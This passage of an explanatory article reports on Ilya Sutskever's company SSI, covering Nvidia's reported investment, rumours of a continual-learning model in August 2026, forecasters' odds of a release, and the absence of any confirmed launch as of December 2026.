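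The companies did not say how much Nvidia had invested. Press reports, including eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026), usually put the figure at $5 billion. Nvidia was probably already a shareholder, since Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* had reported an earlier investment in April 2025, citing one source. SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's chips, according to 余.

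Sutskever said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up" and that a big Nvidia computer would let it do so. In the interview he had claimed that SSI already had enough computing power to prove its ideas, but accepted that much more would help it build the best possible system. SSI therefore seems to believe it has moved from proving an idea to building with it.

Outsiders have little evidence for judging SSI's research, which the company guards closely. Nvidia said it had obtained "rare access" to the research before joining the partnership, but it also stood to sell SSI chips. Semafor was sceptical because AI breakthroughs don't usually happen in secret.

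The announcement mentions no model or release date. It still calls SSI the world's first "straight-shot" laboratory, eight months after Sutskever's "Maybe". This shows that SSI had not publicly replaced that plan, though the plan may have changed, since companies often reuse old descriptions of themselves in press releases.

### The rumoured first model

In early August Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to launch its first model that month. Around 25 August, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that he had just gained access to a new model and that it would be the year's most important release. He didn't name the model, but his firm has also invested in SSI, so people guessed it was SSI's. On the same day Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, passed on a rumour, which he said he couldn't verify, that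 a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) treated all three as clues to an SSI model.

Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* added a University of Toronto researcher's account of trying an anonymous company's model, which he said knew everything he had written in the last 15 years. The newspaper also reported speculation that SSI's model could update its weights while reading a document. That would fit Sutskever's interest in continual learning, but neither he nor SSI confirmed it. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant whom Globes consulted for its Hebrew version, doubted the supposed advance, and the article raised the possibility that continual learning would be an obstacle.

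Casado may have meant a different company. On 15 September, the startup TypeSafe AI launched Jev, a model that produces probabilities for other software to act on instead of text. Andreessen Horowitz led an $870 million funding round for TypeSafe in October, Infobae reported. This is also a guess, and Jev doesn't match the Toronto researcher's description, but Casado's post is no clearer a reference to SSI than to TypeSafe.

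The forecasting firm FutureSearch thought Baker's claim was significant, but in August it gave SSI only an 8% chance of publicly releasing or announcing anything in 2026. SSI had produced no model, product or paper in more than two years. FutureSearch interpreted the Nvidia deal as a sign that SSI was starting a long period of training on new machines, and thought a release in 2027 was much more plausible.

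FutureSearch estimated a 29% chance that SSI's first public output by the end of 2028 would be a research publication or a public demonstration, and a 24% chance that it would be a limited hosted model or an API. A demonstration might satisfy Sutskever's wish to show people the AI but would give SSI almost none of the information about faults that OpenAI gets from its users.

August passed without a confirmed launch. On 22 October Singh still described SSI as a company with one goal and one product, and mentioned no release. When Zvi introduced mid-November's new models, he named several from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but none from SSI. As of early December 2026, nobody has confirmed that SSI has released a model to the public or to selected users. It may be testing one privately, but testers who can't say whose model they are using can do little to show the public what SSI has built.
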